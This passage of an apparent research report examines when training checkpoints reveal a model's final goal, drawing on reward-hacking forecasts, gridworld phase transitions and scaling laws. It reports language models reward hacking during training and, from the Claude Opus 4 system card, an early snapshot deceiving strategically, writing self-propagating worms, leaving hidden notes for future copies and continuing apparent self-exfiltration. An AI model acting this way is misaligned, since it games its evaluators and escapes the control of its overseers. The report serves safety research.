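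The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. For each kind of exploit, the researchers fitted a line to the first few estimates and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. The rate exceeded 10% in 6 of the 16 cases. Pairing each of these with each of the other 10 gives 60 pairs. With checkpoints up to about step 5, the case that exceeded 10% had the steeper slope in 90% of the pairs. With checkpoints up to about step 14, it had the steeper slope in all of them.

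The researchers call this task too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from a model trained on ordinary material, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model trained on exploits from one that wasn't. The other two negatives came from the model trained on exploits, but they account for only 12 of the 60 pairs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the real problem of predicting which exploits will emerge within one reinforcement learning run.

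### Warnings from one checkpoint to the next

Some hacks don't involve a known flaw in a test. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a learned reward model stands in for human ratings, and a language model can learn to give answers that the reward model scores higher but people would consider worse. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) studied this in small models, about the size of GPT-2, by comparing answers to the same 64 prompts at successive checkpoints. It counted a change as reward hacking if the reward model's score went up while another language model judged the new answer to be worse.

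He then tried to predict these changes from what was known at the earlier checkpoint, including both scores, the length of the answer and the reward model's uncertainty. Given a hacking case and a non-hacking case, a simple statistical model rated the hacking case as riskier in 82.1% of pairs. It caught 78.9% of the hacks, but only 16.7% of its alarms were correct, because just 6.6% of the test cases were hacks. In a test set of about 576 changes, it raised roughly 180 alarms and caught 30 of the 38 hacks.

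Chance variation in the scores could also explain some of this success. The model predicted hacking more often when the judge's previous score was high and the reward model's previous score was low. Scores that are unusually high or low by chance tend to move back towards the average. This alone would make the judge's score fall and the reward model's rise, which the study counts as hacking. Abahana used one judgement per answer, so he couldn't separate chance variation from a real decline.

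The data used to fit the model and the data used to test it also shared prompts and training runs, so the results don't show that the warning would work in a new run. Each warning predicts only as far as the next checkpoint, not to the end of training. Abahana recommends using the warnings to decide which cases need closer review, not to certify that a model is safe.

His comparison of averages with individual prompts may be more useful. In 3 of 12 training settings, some individual prompts showed reward hacking between checkpoints, but the average scores did not. Developers who inspect a checkpoint should therefore look at each test environment separately, since a proxy that appears in only a few of them may not show up in the average.

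### From known hacks to unknown proxies

None of these language-model studies forecasts an unknown proxy under a correct reward. Beigi and colleagues needed a set of known hacks for their questions, and EleutherAI needed examples of each exploit to produce its openings. Abahana didn't need a list of hacks, but he did need a judge whose verdicts could differ from the reward. If the reward is correct, such a judge has no reward errors to detect in the training environments.

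Trends across checkpoints may also be less predictive for a proxy goal than for a reward hack. A hack that earns more than an honest attempt becomes more common as training reinforces it, so a rising rate is likely to keep rising. A proxy has no such steady advantage over the intended goal. If an agent sought the coin slightly less often at each of three checkpoints, the decline may or may not continue.

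But a proxy may be visible sooner than a hack. The model in Beigi and colleagues' experiment had to discover exploits before training could reinforce them. If simplicity bias works in agents as it does in classifiers, a proxy based on a simple feature could guide behaviour as soon as the agent is competent. The agent's current preference might then predict its later preference better than the trend across checkpoints does. Nobody seems to have tested this by following agents from their first competent checkpoint to the end of training across many seeds.

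Developers could reuse parts of the methods. They can test every checkpoint in the same set of distinguishing environments, so that a change in the result reflects a change in the agent. They can also adapt the clustering that found the green leaves, perhaps by sorting ordinary training levels by an early checkpoint's value estimate and looking for what the highest-rated ones have in common. If all of these show a long wall, the wall becomes a candidate proxy even if nobody had thought of it.

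Clustering worked for classifiers because the training pictures included exceptions, such as insects without leaves. But in CoinRun's training levels the coin was always by the wall, so no way of sorting those levels could separate the two. Developers would have to add levels with the coin elsewhere, at least for testing, before an early checkpoint could show which one the agent pursues.

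## Can a later phase change overturn an early reading?

Levels that distinguish between possible goals can show which one a checkpoint pursues, but the agent may adopt a different goal later in the same run. Elliott and colleagues observed this in a task simple enough that they could calculate each checkpoint's performance exactly.

### Three phases in a gridworld

Their agent is a mouse on an empty 11-by-11 grid. Reaching a piece of cheese earns 1 point, discounted by a factor γ for every step after the first, so with γ = 0.98 an 11-step route earns about 0.82 points. The task is the cheese maze that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, simplified by removing the inner walls. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the other 60%.

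The return stayed nearly constant for long stretches, which Elliott and colleagues call phases, and rose quickly between them. In the first phase, the agent moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. In the second, it still moved only up and left, but it took a route through the cheese if there was one and otherwise ended up in the corner. In the third, it went straight to the cheese.

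Developers who inspected a checkpoint from the second phase would find that it took the shortest route to the cheese whenever the cheese was in the corner, so it would pass the competence check. When the cheese was below it or to its right, it would run to the corner instead. The developers would conclude that the corner was the agent's proxy goal, and their forecast would be wrong because the agent later abandoned that goal.

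There were two reasons to doubt such a forecast. First, an agent that ignored the cheese would not favor routes through it, so comparing the agent's routes with visible and invisible cheese would have shown that it was already using the cheese's position. Second, the corner policy earned much less than full reward. An agent that moves only up and left can reach a randomly placed cheese from about 29% of starting positions, so it would miss the cheese in about 42% of all training episodes. The proxies that worry developers most lose far less reward than that, so this experiment is weaker evidence that training would remove them.

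Elliott and colleagues trained 25 agents that differed only in their seeds and detected all three phases in 23 of them, so at least 92% of the runs reached the third phase. But they had chosen the settings to maximize the number of runs with both transitions, so the figure doesn't indicate how often agents drop an early proxy in other tasks.

The two settings that mattered most were how often the cheese was placed at random and the discount factor. Changing them shifted the transitions between phases and sometimes made agents skip the second phase. When the cheese is placed at random more often, an agent that heads for the corner loses more reward, so it has more to gain from moving to the third phase. A lower discount factor makes long routes less valuable, which gives the agent more reason to stop wandering up and left at random.

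### Why a simple goal can come first

Elliott and colleagues explain the phases with singular learning theory, a statistical theory of how learners trade accuracy against complexity. The theory describes an idealized learner that spreads probability over all possible settings of the network's weights. As the number of episodes grows, the learner shifts probability towards settings with lower regret G, the average shortfall from the best possible return.

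A policy can have a high probability because its regret is low, or because many settings of the weights produce it or something nearly as good. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the second property. For a given setting, the volume of nearby settings whose regret is at most ε higher is roughly proportional to ε^λ when ε is small. Halving ε divides this volume by about 1,000 if λ is 10, and by about a million if λ is 20. A policy with a low λ is simple in this sense.

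The theory combines the two properties in a quantity called the free energy. After n episodes, it is approximately

nG + λ ln n,

and most of the probability goes to the policy with the lowest free energy. Regret counts in proportion to n, but complexity counts only in proportion to the logarithm of n. A simple proxy can therefore win at first despite its higher regret, and lose later to a more complex policy that pursues the intended goal. The change comes when

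n / ln n = (difference in λ) / (difference in G).

Suppose the intended goal's λ is 10 higher than the proxy's, and the proxy's regret is 0.01 higher.

| Episodes (n) | Penalty for the proxy's extra regret (0.01n) | Penalty for the intended goal's extra complexity (10 ln n) | Policy with more probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | Proxy |
| About 9,100 | 91 | 91 | Neither |
| 20,000 | 200 | 99 | Intended goal |

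The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. The odds go from about 19,000 to 1 in favour of the proxy at 8,000 episodes to about 2,700 to 1 against it at 10,000. A developer who tested the learner at 8,000 episodes would see almost no sign of the coming change.

The difference in regret depends on how often training penalizes the proxy. If the proxy adds 0.1 regret on average in a distinguishing episode and none in the others, a difference of 0.01 means that 10% of episodes are distinguishing. If only 1% are, the difference falls to 0.001 and the phase change comes after about 117,000 episodes instead of 9,100. By then the learner has met about 1,170 distinguishing episodes, compared with about 910 in the first case. The number of distinguishing episodes needed is thus fairly similar, but the learner takes much longer to meet them when they are rare, and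 it keeps the proxy if training contains none.

This fits Abdel Sadek and colleagues' finding that longer training slightly lowered the share of distinguishing levels needed in the dish task. But the formula suggests a larger effect, since training about 13 times as long should make up for a share 10 times smaller.

Developers can't use the formula to schedule inspections, because n is not a count of gradient steps. Each gradient step in the gridworld used 9,600 levels, so a literal reading of the example would put the change within the first step of training. A full run had 8,138 steps and about 78 million episodes. Elliott and colleagues match n to the total number of episodes as best they can, but say nobody has yet worked out how the idealized learner relates to gradient descent. The formula also leaves out smaller terms, and the learner's initial probability distribution can delay or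 remove a transition.

Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, had already conjectured that most sudden changes during training are phase transitions in the theory's sense. They acknowledged a difficulty, because physicists don't speak of phase transitions in a single particle, and a training run is more like a single particle than a whole distribution.

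The gridworld results support the theory's qualitative prediction that policies become more complex as their regret falls. In 23 runs with the cheese fixed in the corner in about a third of episodes, the average estimate of λ was 31 in the first phase, 107 in the second and 562 in the third. Elliott and colleagues contrast this with the common assumption that training refines and extends earlier policies. If they are right, a later policy can work in a fundamentally different way from an earlier one, and the checkpoint's goal may be only the best simple solution so far.

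### Temporary and late-arriving proxies

A phase change can make an early reading wrong in two ways. If the proxy is temporary, as it was in the gridworld agent, the reading is a false alarm because the finished model no longer pursues the proxy found at the checkpoint. An early reading can also miss a proxy that develops later, since the checkpoint appears to pursue the intended goal even though the finished model pursues something else.

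A false alarm may lead developers to add levels or restart a run that would have corrected itself. After a miss, they may release an agent they believe they have checked. One proxy may also replace another, so that developers remove the first and never test for the second.

The theory makes temporary proxies easier to explain. Early in training, an agent rarely pursues the intended goal perfectly, and a proxy can earn more reward than a clumsy attempt at that goal. But if the reward is correct, no policy can earn more than one that pursues the intended goal perfectly.

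Suppose an agent in a platform game, early in training, walks to the coin when the coin is visible and wanders otherwise. If the coin is always at the far right, the agent reaches it sooner by running right from the start, so training reinforces running right. The agent may eventually stop looking for the coin. In levels with the coin elsewhere, the early checkpoint would often go to the coin, while the finished agent would run past it.

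A proxy could also appear late in training because it is simpler. If two policies earn the same return in training, the difference in their free energy depends only on λ, and the advantage of the simpler one grows with n. Simplification does seem to continue after performance levels off. In the gridworld, the estimate of λ gradually fell during the third phase in every run, although the policy hardly changed. It is an open question whether the same process can replace an intended goal with a simpler proxy, and the literature seems to lack a clear example under a correct reward. The nearest parallel is reward hacking under a faulty reward, which became sustained only after more than 160 steps in Beigi and colleagues' experiment.

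Following the trend from one checkpoint to the next may not help with either error. In a comment on the post by Hoogland and colleagues, the user johnswentworth argues that observers have plenty of time to see where behaviour is heading within a phase, but that extrapolation fails at the transitions. He concludes that the transitions matter most for safety.

### Changes that the reward doesn't show

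Each phase change in the gridworld raised the return, so developers who plotted the return would have known that something had changed. They could then have discarded the old reading and tested the agent again. But a switch between two goals that earn the same reward in training would not show up in the plot.

Grokking shows that a network can change a great deal while its training score stays flat. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small networks, similar to language models, that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks soon got nearly all the training examples right but did poorly on new ones. *ILDR* (2026) recounts that they abruptly began to get the new ones right much later, sometimes thousands of steps after the training error had flattened.

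In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network was doing. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it had learned to add with trigonometric identities, and the part of the network that did this grew gradually while the score on new examples was still low. The score rose suddenly once this part was complete and training removed the parts that had memorized the training examples.

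They tracked the hidden growth with progress measures, which are numbers calculated from a network's internals that change smoothly while a mechanism forms. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) credits Barak and colleagues with introducing the idea in 2022, for a task in which the network has to determine whether a few hidden input positions contain an odd or even number of ones.

*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) explains Nanda and colleagues' method, which splits the network's output into a part that follows the correct rule and a remainder. If the rule-following part alone gets better on new examples, the general solution is forming. If the remainder alone still fits the training examples, the network still relies on memorization. A similar split would be useful for an agent, separating the part of the network that steers it toward the coin from the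 part that steers it toward the wall.

Some sudden changes in behaviour result only from how researchers measure it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple proof. If an underlying score s rises smoothly, and a test returns 1 when s has reached a threshold τ and 0 otherwise, the test result jumps when s reaches τ even though nothing jumped inside the network. Counting which object an agent reaches first can have the same effect, so developers should also record the probability of each move. But this won't smooth out every change. Elliott and colleagues calculated regret from the agent's exact action probabilities, without a threshold, and it still fell sharply.

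Progress measures have a serious limitation as a forecast. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers usually derive them from the mechanism in a finished network and then apply them to its earlier checkpoints. Developers in the middle of a main run don't have the finished network, so they would have to take a measure from another run, and it might not carry over. Beigi and colleagues' activation signals have the same problem.

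*Two Speeds of Learning* offers measures that need no task-specific analysis, and reports that they reveal hidden progress in all the settings tested but are harder to interpret in terms of the task. Developers might see from such a measure that a checkpoint is changing, but not which goal it is moving towards.

It is unclear how often grokking happens in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed, though researchers could produce it with other kinds of data by starting from greatly enlarged weights. Grokking shows that a flat training score doesn't rule out a hidden change, but it is poor evidence that a large main run will undergo one.

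For agents, the closest thing to a progress measure may be the local learning coefficient. Elliott and colleagues also estimated it using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where second-phase and third-phase agents both perform perfectly. The average estimate still differed, at 103 in the second phase and 246 in the third, and the estimate often spiked or suddenly changed slope at the transition. Estimates from levels where behaviour can't distinguish the goals may therefore still show that the agent has changed.

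But the estimates varied widely, especially in the third phase. Each estimate took about five GPU-hours, while training a whole agent took about three. A higher coefficient doesn't show which goal the agent now pursues, so developers would still need to test it in a distinguishing environment.

The coefficient may not give much advance notice of a phase transition. Daniel Murfet, who worked on both the gridworld paper and the 2023 post, calls training and test performance lagging indicators of a transition. In a comment on the post, he says measures like this one had seemed to show that a transition was under way earlier than performance did, but he didn't know whether they could detect a new structure as it began to form. Hoogland and colleagues hoped that detecting transitions would let developers intervene or stop training before misaligned values formed. They also listed ways the plan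 could fail, including that too few important structures might form in transitions, or that transitions might be so frequent that nobody could sort out the ones that matter.

### A pilot's own phase changes

Developers worried about later phase changes can train a pilot to the end, so that its final goal reflects its own phase changes. A gridworld pilot tested after 8,138 steps would nearly always have gone straight to the cheese, so nobody would have named the corner as its final proxy.

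This works only if the same changes happen in the pilot. Suppose, using the idealized learner again, that the change comes after 9,100 episodes. A pilot of 5,000 episodes ends with the proxy, but a main run of 50,000 ends with the intended goal. If distinguishing episodes are rarer and the change comes after 117,000 episodes, both runs end with the proxy and the pilot's forecast is correct. The forecast is wrong when the change comes after the pilot's length but before the main run ends. A checkpoint from episode 5,000 of the main run gives a wrong forecast in the same case, so a short pilot has no advantage here.

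A smaller network can train for as many episodes as the main run with less compute. But the local learning coefficient depends on how a particular network's weights produce a policy. The gap in complexity between the proxy and the intended goal may therefore differ in a small network, in which case the phase change will come earlier or later than in the main run. If the small network can't represent the more complex policy, it will never go through the phase change.

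The environment settings matter as well. For the change from the first phase to the second, Elliott and colleagues fitted the number of gradient steps with the formula

−180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1 / (1 − γ),

where α is the share of episodes with the cheese in a random place. Its worst error was 9.1%. With α at 0.6, the formula gives about 740 steps for γ = 0.97 and about 1,740 for γ = 0.99. A developer who lowered the discount factor slightly in a pilot, perhaps to make it learn faster, could shift this phase change a long way.

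The effect of α is harder to explain. In the formula, more random positions increase the number of steps, even though Elliott and colleagues reason that these positions give the agent more incentive to leave the first phase. Developers therefore can't rely on incentives alone to predict how changing the pilot's environments will move its transitions. The formula also covers only the first transition, not the one in which the agent gives up the corner.

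The seed mattered less in this task. Most runs went through the same phases, though some agents also went through a rarer phase in which they took the best route to cheese on one side of them but not on the other.

Completed pilots are still useful for interpreting a main run's checkpoints. If 20 pilots all head for a corner halfway through training and all later stop doing so, a main-run checkpoint that heads for the corner is less alarming. To see this pattern, developers need to save and test the pilots' intermediate checkpoints as well as the finished pilots.

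### When developers change the training

An early reading can also become outdated because the developers respond to it. Anthropic describes such a case in the May 2025 system card, or safety report, for its language model Claude Opus 4. The company tested snapshots of the model throughout fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, and asked Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to assess an early one.

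Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some tests, the snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised against deploying it, even internally.

Anthropic thinks these findings arose largely because the snapshot readily obeyed harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up a model's task. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue some goal no matter what. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and, because it didn't think the omission was the only cause, made several other changes to the training.

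The released model behaved differently in Anthropic's own tests. For example, when a system prompt told early snapshots to sell sham medical products through an advice app, they complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models. Anthropic had no results for the final model on Apollo's tests, but judged from similar scenarios that the model behaved roughly like other deployed models.

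Anthropic deliberately altered the training between the two assessments, so this is not evidence of a spontaneous phase change. It also doesn't show that the early reading was a poor forecast, because nobody knows what the snapshot would have become under the original plan. The reading was useful because it led to a different outcome. To test the forecast, Anthropic would have had to train a branch of the snapshot to the end without the changes.

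The earliest snapshots were difficult to assess because they were often incoherent and behaved differently from one episode to the next. Their stated goals ranged from spreading internet memes to ending human civilization. The final model usually stated only harmless goals. A goal that appears in one conversation but not the next is weak evidence about what a model will pursue later.

Some early findings did carry over to the released model. If a prompt made it appear that the model had already begun to copy itself out of Anthropic's servers, the model would generally continue. Anthropic found that its ordinary training did little to penalize this and added specific countermeasures only very late, so the behaviour largely remained at release. The contrast with the sham medical products suggests that developers should ask whether the rest of the training will penalize each behaviour they find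 early, and should repeat the inspection after any major change of plan. As Brown and Young note, developers usually train frontier models in several stages, so an early reading may precede several planned changes in training.

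## At what fraction of training does inspection become informative?

No study seems to have established what fraction of training must pass before a checkpoint generally reveals the finished model's goal. Inspection is informative if it predicts that goal better than a guess made without looking at the checkpoint. The closest evidence is about language model loss and the onset of reward hacking.

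### How early the loss becomes predictable

A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss of a large training run from smaller or shorter ones. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitted more than 1,000 of them. They collected loss records covering 1.9 million training steps from 485 language models in more than 40 families. Models in a family share an architecture and a source of training data but differ in size and in how much data they see. The formula is

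L = e^E + e^A / P^α + e^B / D^β,

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens so far, and the other letters are constants fitted to each family. If all the data come from early checkpoints of the target run, P never changes and only the last term needs extrapolating. The researchers tested forecasts against several checkpoints near the end of training, because the loss fluctuates from one to the next. They conclude that it is generally possible to estimate a model's final loss from about a third of the way through training.

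The very start of training was of little use even for predicting loss, because early losses often spike or rise and fit the formula poorly. For some model families, predictions that included the first 10 billion tokens were off by more than 15%, and leaving those tokens out reduced the error to between 4% and 10%. Choshen and colleagues' best error was typically about 4%, which is about as much as the loss can vary with the initial weights.

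An invented example shows why a third of the run can be enough. Suppose β is 0.3 and the last term makes up a fifth of the loss at that stage of training. Tripling the data multiplies this term by 3^(−0.3), or about 0.72, so the total loss falls by less than 6% over the remaining two thirds of the run. Even a developer who predicted no further change would be off by only about 6%.

Goals are harder to extrapolate than loss. Loss is an average over a large amount of text, falls along a curve of known general shape, and ends up similar across seeds. A goal is a category, and there is no known curve that leads from pursuing the coin to pursuing the wall. Developers can measure how often an agent chooses the coin in levels where the coin and the wall are apart, but that number can change abruptly, and training on levels where they are together may not push it in either direction.

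*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) trained language models that could follow either a rule based on sentence structure or one based on word order. Training loss and accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences were stable during training and consistent across seeds, but on sentences where the two rules gave different answers, some runs settled on one rule while others kept switching. For a run that keeps switching, no checkpoint gives a reliable forecast, because even the last one only shows which rule the model happened to be following when training stopped.

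*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) used a run's settings and its records from the first five epochs to predict its final test accuracy. In six domains, the predictions explained 92% to 99% of the variation between runs, and they were already useful after one epoch. But two runs can reach the same accuracy by relying on different features, so this result doesn't show that five epochs are enough to identify a goal.

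In reinforcement learning, even reward may take longer to become predictable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models a language model's pass rate R after an amount of compute C as an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the level at which the curve flattens, C_mid is the compute at which half the improvement has happened, and B sets how steep the curve is. The fits were more stable without the earliest part of training, so they usually start after about 1,500 GPU-hours.

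Early points on such a curve are a poor guide to where it will end. When C is much smaller than C_mid, R − R₀ is approximately (A − R₀)(C / C_mid)^B, so a curve that soon reaches a low plateau can look much like one that reaches a high plateau later. Suppose B is 1. One run will eventually gain 30 percentage points and has its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours, while another will gain 60 points and has its midpoint at 20,000. They have gained 2.7 and 2.9 points after 1,000 GPU-hours, but 27 and 50 points after 100,000.

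*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that extrapolations of reinforcement learning scores were very reliable up to twice the compute used for the fit, both for mathematics and for averages over several domains, but less reliable for coding and planning. Extrapolating to twice the compute means forecasting the end of a run from its halfway point, whereas a third of the run was enough to forecast the loss.

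### Warnings of reward hacking as shares of the run

In the coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues, warning signs appeared before sustained hacking began at step 164. The middle column shows the step at which each sign appeared as a percentage of 164. The last column shows it as a percentage of 200, because the run lasted at least 200 steps.

| Event | Step | Share of the time to sustained hacking | Largest possible training fraction |
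|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment passes its threshold | 27 | 16% | 14% |
| Proxy recognition passes its threshold | 47 | 29% | 24% |
| Exploit reasoning passes its threshold | 103 | 63% | 52% |
| Combined score reaches 0.35 | 124 | 76% | 62% |
| Sustained hacking begins | 164 | 100% | 82% |

The earliest sign was the least specific. The signs that pointed more clearly to hacking appeared more than 60% of the way to sustained hacking. A developer who inspected the model only at step 40 would have found that it could assess correctness but could not yet explain exploits well.

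These percentages come from one setting, with one kind of task and three known weaknesses in the tests. They also depend on the thresholds. Beigi and colleagues call the threshold of 0.35 descriptive and report that the combined score also crossed nearby thresholds before hacking started, but a different threshold would change the 76%. Developers can calculate these percentages only after hacking has started, so at step 103 of a new run they would not know whether 63% or 20% of the time to hacking had passed.

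The time until hacking appeared varied even within the same model. When the faulty reward returned after a period of correct reward, hacking came back much sooner than the first time. The combined score was already high before the faulty reward returned.

Different hacks also appear at different points in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduced six forms of hacking in models whose reward depended on written grading criteria. Models tended to exploit a preference for a certain tone or certain words early in training, and a preference for self-praise later. If proxies vary in the same way, a checkpoint could reveal a proxy based on colour but be too early to reveal one based on route length.

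### Why the share of steps is a poor clock

The simplest plan is to inspect the main run after a fixed share of its steps, such as 25%. This assumes that different runs reach the same stage of learning at that point, which can be false for at least three reasons.

Inspecting at a given fraction of training can mean inspecting before or after the proxy changes, depending on the length of the run. Suppose agents abandon an early proxy around step 2,000, however long they will train. An inspection at 10% of training would come before the change in a 10,000-step run (step 1,000) but after it in a 40,000-step run (step 4,000). Extending a run also lowers the training fraction of every saved checkpoint without changing the checkpoints themselves.

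The learning rate often changes during a run too, so the steps are not equally large. If it falls linearly to zero, the share of the total learning rate used after a fraction f of the steps is 1 − (1 − f)². This is 19% after a tenth of the steps, 44% after a quarter and 75% after half. With a constant learning rate, it would be 10%, 25% and 50%. The total is only a rough measure of how far the weights can move, but it shows that two runs of equal length can be at different stages of training after half their steps. Choshen and colleagues treated the effect of the schedule as negligible when they fitted their laws, and suggest this may be one reason the laws fitted the start of training badly.

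The third reason is that models learn at different speeds in different runs, sometimes even with identical settings. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) trained generative models to follow a parity rule, which concerns whether a group of inputs contains an odd or even number of ones. In a difficult version with limited data, one type of model began to learn the rule between about 2,000 and 20,000 steps, depending on the run. With smaller groups, models learned the rule abruptly and at nearly the same time for every seed. Inspecting at a fixed point in training is therefore riskiest when the model can barely learn the rule.

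When reward hacking begins depends on the training recipe and on chance. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four promising orders for the same set of coding problems. In real training runs, these orders delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. A checkpoint saved 60% of the way to hacking under a typical standard order would be only about 30% of the way there under one of the chosen orders. The researchers also used five real runs of each recipe to estimate the median onset in five more runs of the same recipe, and the estimates were off by 23.5% on average.

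Small changes in the settings can also shift the timing of phase changes. When the cheese is placed randomly in half of the episodes, the formula of Elliott and colleagues puts the gridworld's first phase change at about 8% of a full run for a discount factor of 0.97, and at about 21% for 0.99. An inspection at 15% would therefore fall in the second phase at 0.97 but in the first at 0.99.

Some changes inside a model happen at a predictable point in training. An induction head is a part of a language model that continues a repeated sequence by copying what came after it the last time. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that a formula based on batch size (how much text the model processes in each step) and context length (how long each passage is) predicted when these heads would appear. In six configurations with three seeds each, the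 timing varied little between seeds. The forecast depends on the training settings rather than on the fraction of training completed.

In certain families of models, the loss also follows a similar course when measured against the share of training completed. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) trained models of different sizes, each for the length that uses compute most efficiently. After rescaling, their loss curves were nearly identical when plotted against the share of compute used. *Abra* (2026) reports the same for six image-generating models, whose curves came together within the first 15% of training. But the rescaling uses each run's final loss, and matching loss curves don't show that the models adopt or drop a goal at the same point in training.

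### Competence and phase changes as clocks

Developers could inspect an agent once it reaches a set level of competence, such as solving 90% of unseen levels drawn from the training mix, rather than after a fixed number of steps. This adjusts for differences in learning speed and rules out checkpoints too weak to have a readable goal.

In the gridworld, waiting for the agent to pass the 90% test would have worked better than inspecting at a fixed fraction of training. Elliott and colleagues note that if one of their runs had stopped at step 2,000, about a quarter of a full run, the agent would have looked misaligned because it preferred the corner to the cheese. Developers who inspected at a fixed 25% would have recorded the corner as its goal. But an agent with this policy misses the cheese far too often to pass the 90% test, so developers using that test would have waited.

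The test worked only because the cheese was often away from the corner in training. If it had been elsewhere in only 1% of episodes, an agent heading for the corner would have passed easily. Competence also stops being a useful measure of training progress once the score is close to its maximum. An agent that solves 98% of levels at both 30% and 80% of training may have changed its goal in between.

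A third possibility is to count the steps since the last phase change. It makes sense to discard readings taken before or during a change and wait until the agent has behaved consistently for some time. This count is still usable after the score has levelled off, provided that developers test for changes in behaviour as well as in the score.

Developers need a reproducible way to date a phase change, because different people may see it in different places on a noisy curve. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* dates the onset of hacking by smoothing two signals and finding the first step at which both pass their thresholds. It repeats this with 12 pairs of thresholds and takes the most common step. Developers could date a change in the agent's goal the same way, perhaps using the share of distinguishing levels in which the agent chooses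 the proxy and the size of the change in its action probabilities.

A long stable period doesn't guarantee that a run has reached its final phase, since the gridworld agents stayed in one phase for a long time before suddenly moving to the next. Developers can't tell from the main run alone whether its latest phase change will be its last.

| Clock | What it adjusts for | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
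| Share of planned steps | Length, if learning takes a fixed share of every run | When runs learn at different speeds or developers change the plan |
| Competence on training levels | Fast and slow learners | When a proxy earns almost full reward, or the score has levelled off |
| Steps since the last phase change | Changes of behaviour during training | When another change is still to come, or nobody noticed the last one |

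### Measuring an answer with pilots

Developers can measure how early a reading becomes informative for their own kind of training. They train several pilots to the end, save checkpoints at different fractions of training, and test every checkpoint and every finished pilot in the same distinguishing environments. They then count how often the reading at each fraction matches the final one.

The count needs a baseline. If most pilots end with the same goal, a developer who always guesses that goal can often be right without inspecting anything, so a reading is useful only if it is right more often than that guess.

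Suppose developers train 20 pilots. Twelve end with proxy A, five with the intended goal and three with proxy B, so always guessing proxy A would be right 60% of the time. The developers inspect each pilot at 10%, 25% and 50% of training. The intervals, calculated with Wilson's method for proportions, show the long-run match rates that are reasonably compatible with each count.

| Training fraction | Matches among the 12 that end with A | Matches among the other 8 | Total matches | 95% interval |
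|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 0 | 12 (60%) | 39% to 78% |
| 25% | 11 | 5 | 16 (80%) | 58% to 92% |
| 50% | 12 | 7 | 19 (95%) | 76% to 99% |

At 10% of training, every pilot appears to pursue proxy A. These readings are right 60% of the time, but only because A is the most common outcome, so inspection at this point is no more accurate than always guessing A.

At 25% of training, the readings do somewhat better than the guess. They are right about five pilots that the guess gets wrong, and wrong about one that the guess gets right. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the readings would still happen about 11% of the time. The developers have some reason to prefer the readings but would need more pilots to be confident.

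At 50% of training, the reading is useful. It corrects seven of the guess's eight errors and adds none, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the methods were equally good. The lower end of the interval is 76%, which is well above 60%, but as many as one reading in four could still be wrong in the long run. With 95 matches in 100 pilots, the interval would narrow to between 89% and 98%.

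The overall match rate can hide the most important error, which is a checkpoint that looks safe in a run that ends with a proxy goal. Suppose the one mismatch at 50% of training is a pilot that appears to pursue the intended goal but ends with proxy B. Six pilots then look safe at that point, and five of them end with the intended goal. The interval for that proportion is 44% to 97%. The developers have good evidence that the readings are usually right, but much weaker evidence that they can trust a reading that looks safe.

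Some checkpoints will fail the competence check and get no reading. Developers should report how many there are and use the most common outcome as their prediction, because leaving them out would make early inspection look better than it is. The last checkpoint is also an unreliable standard if a finished pilot switches between two goals, as some of the language models switched between rules. Developers can test the last few checkpoints and record the pilot's final goal as unsettled if the results differ.

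Developers can use the same pilots to find out which clock works best. Suppose they also read each pilot's goal at the first checkpoint that solves 90% of training levels, and it matches the final goal in 19 cases. The pilots reach that level anywhere between 15% and 45% of the way through training. Competence would then be a better guide than a fixed share of training, because developers could inspect most runs earlier and get the same number of matches. If they compare many clocks and fractions, however, one may do best by luck, so they should check the winner on new pilots.

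This procedure uses pilots to calibrate when to inspect checkpoints. It requires readings to settle at a similar fraction of training in the pilots and the main run, but the pilots don't have to end with the same goal as the main run. Developers can partly test whether the fraction carries over by calibrating on small pilots and then checking the result on a few larger ones. If readings settle at 50% of training in small pilots but at 80% in larger ones, the fraction doesn't carry over, and readings in the main run may settle even later. The calibration also can't account for a phase change that happens only at the main run's size or length, so an inspection point that worked in 19 of 20 pilots could still give a wrong reading for the main run.

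## Which method costs less once restarts and repairs are counted?

The training needed to reach a checkpoint adds no cost if the main run continues, because the developers were going to do it anyway, whereas they pay extra for pilots even if the pilots reveal nothing. If the developers find a harmful proxy at training fraction f and have to start again, they lose a fraction f of the cost of a main run.

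### A cost model

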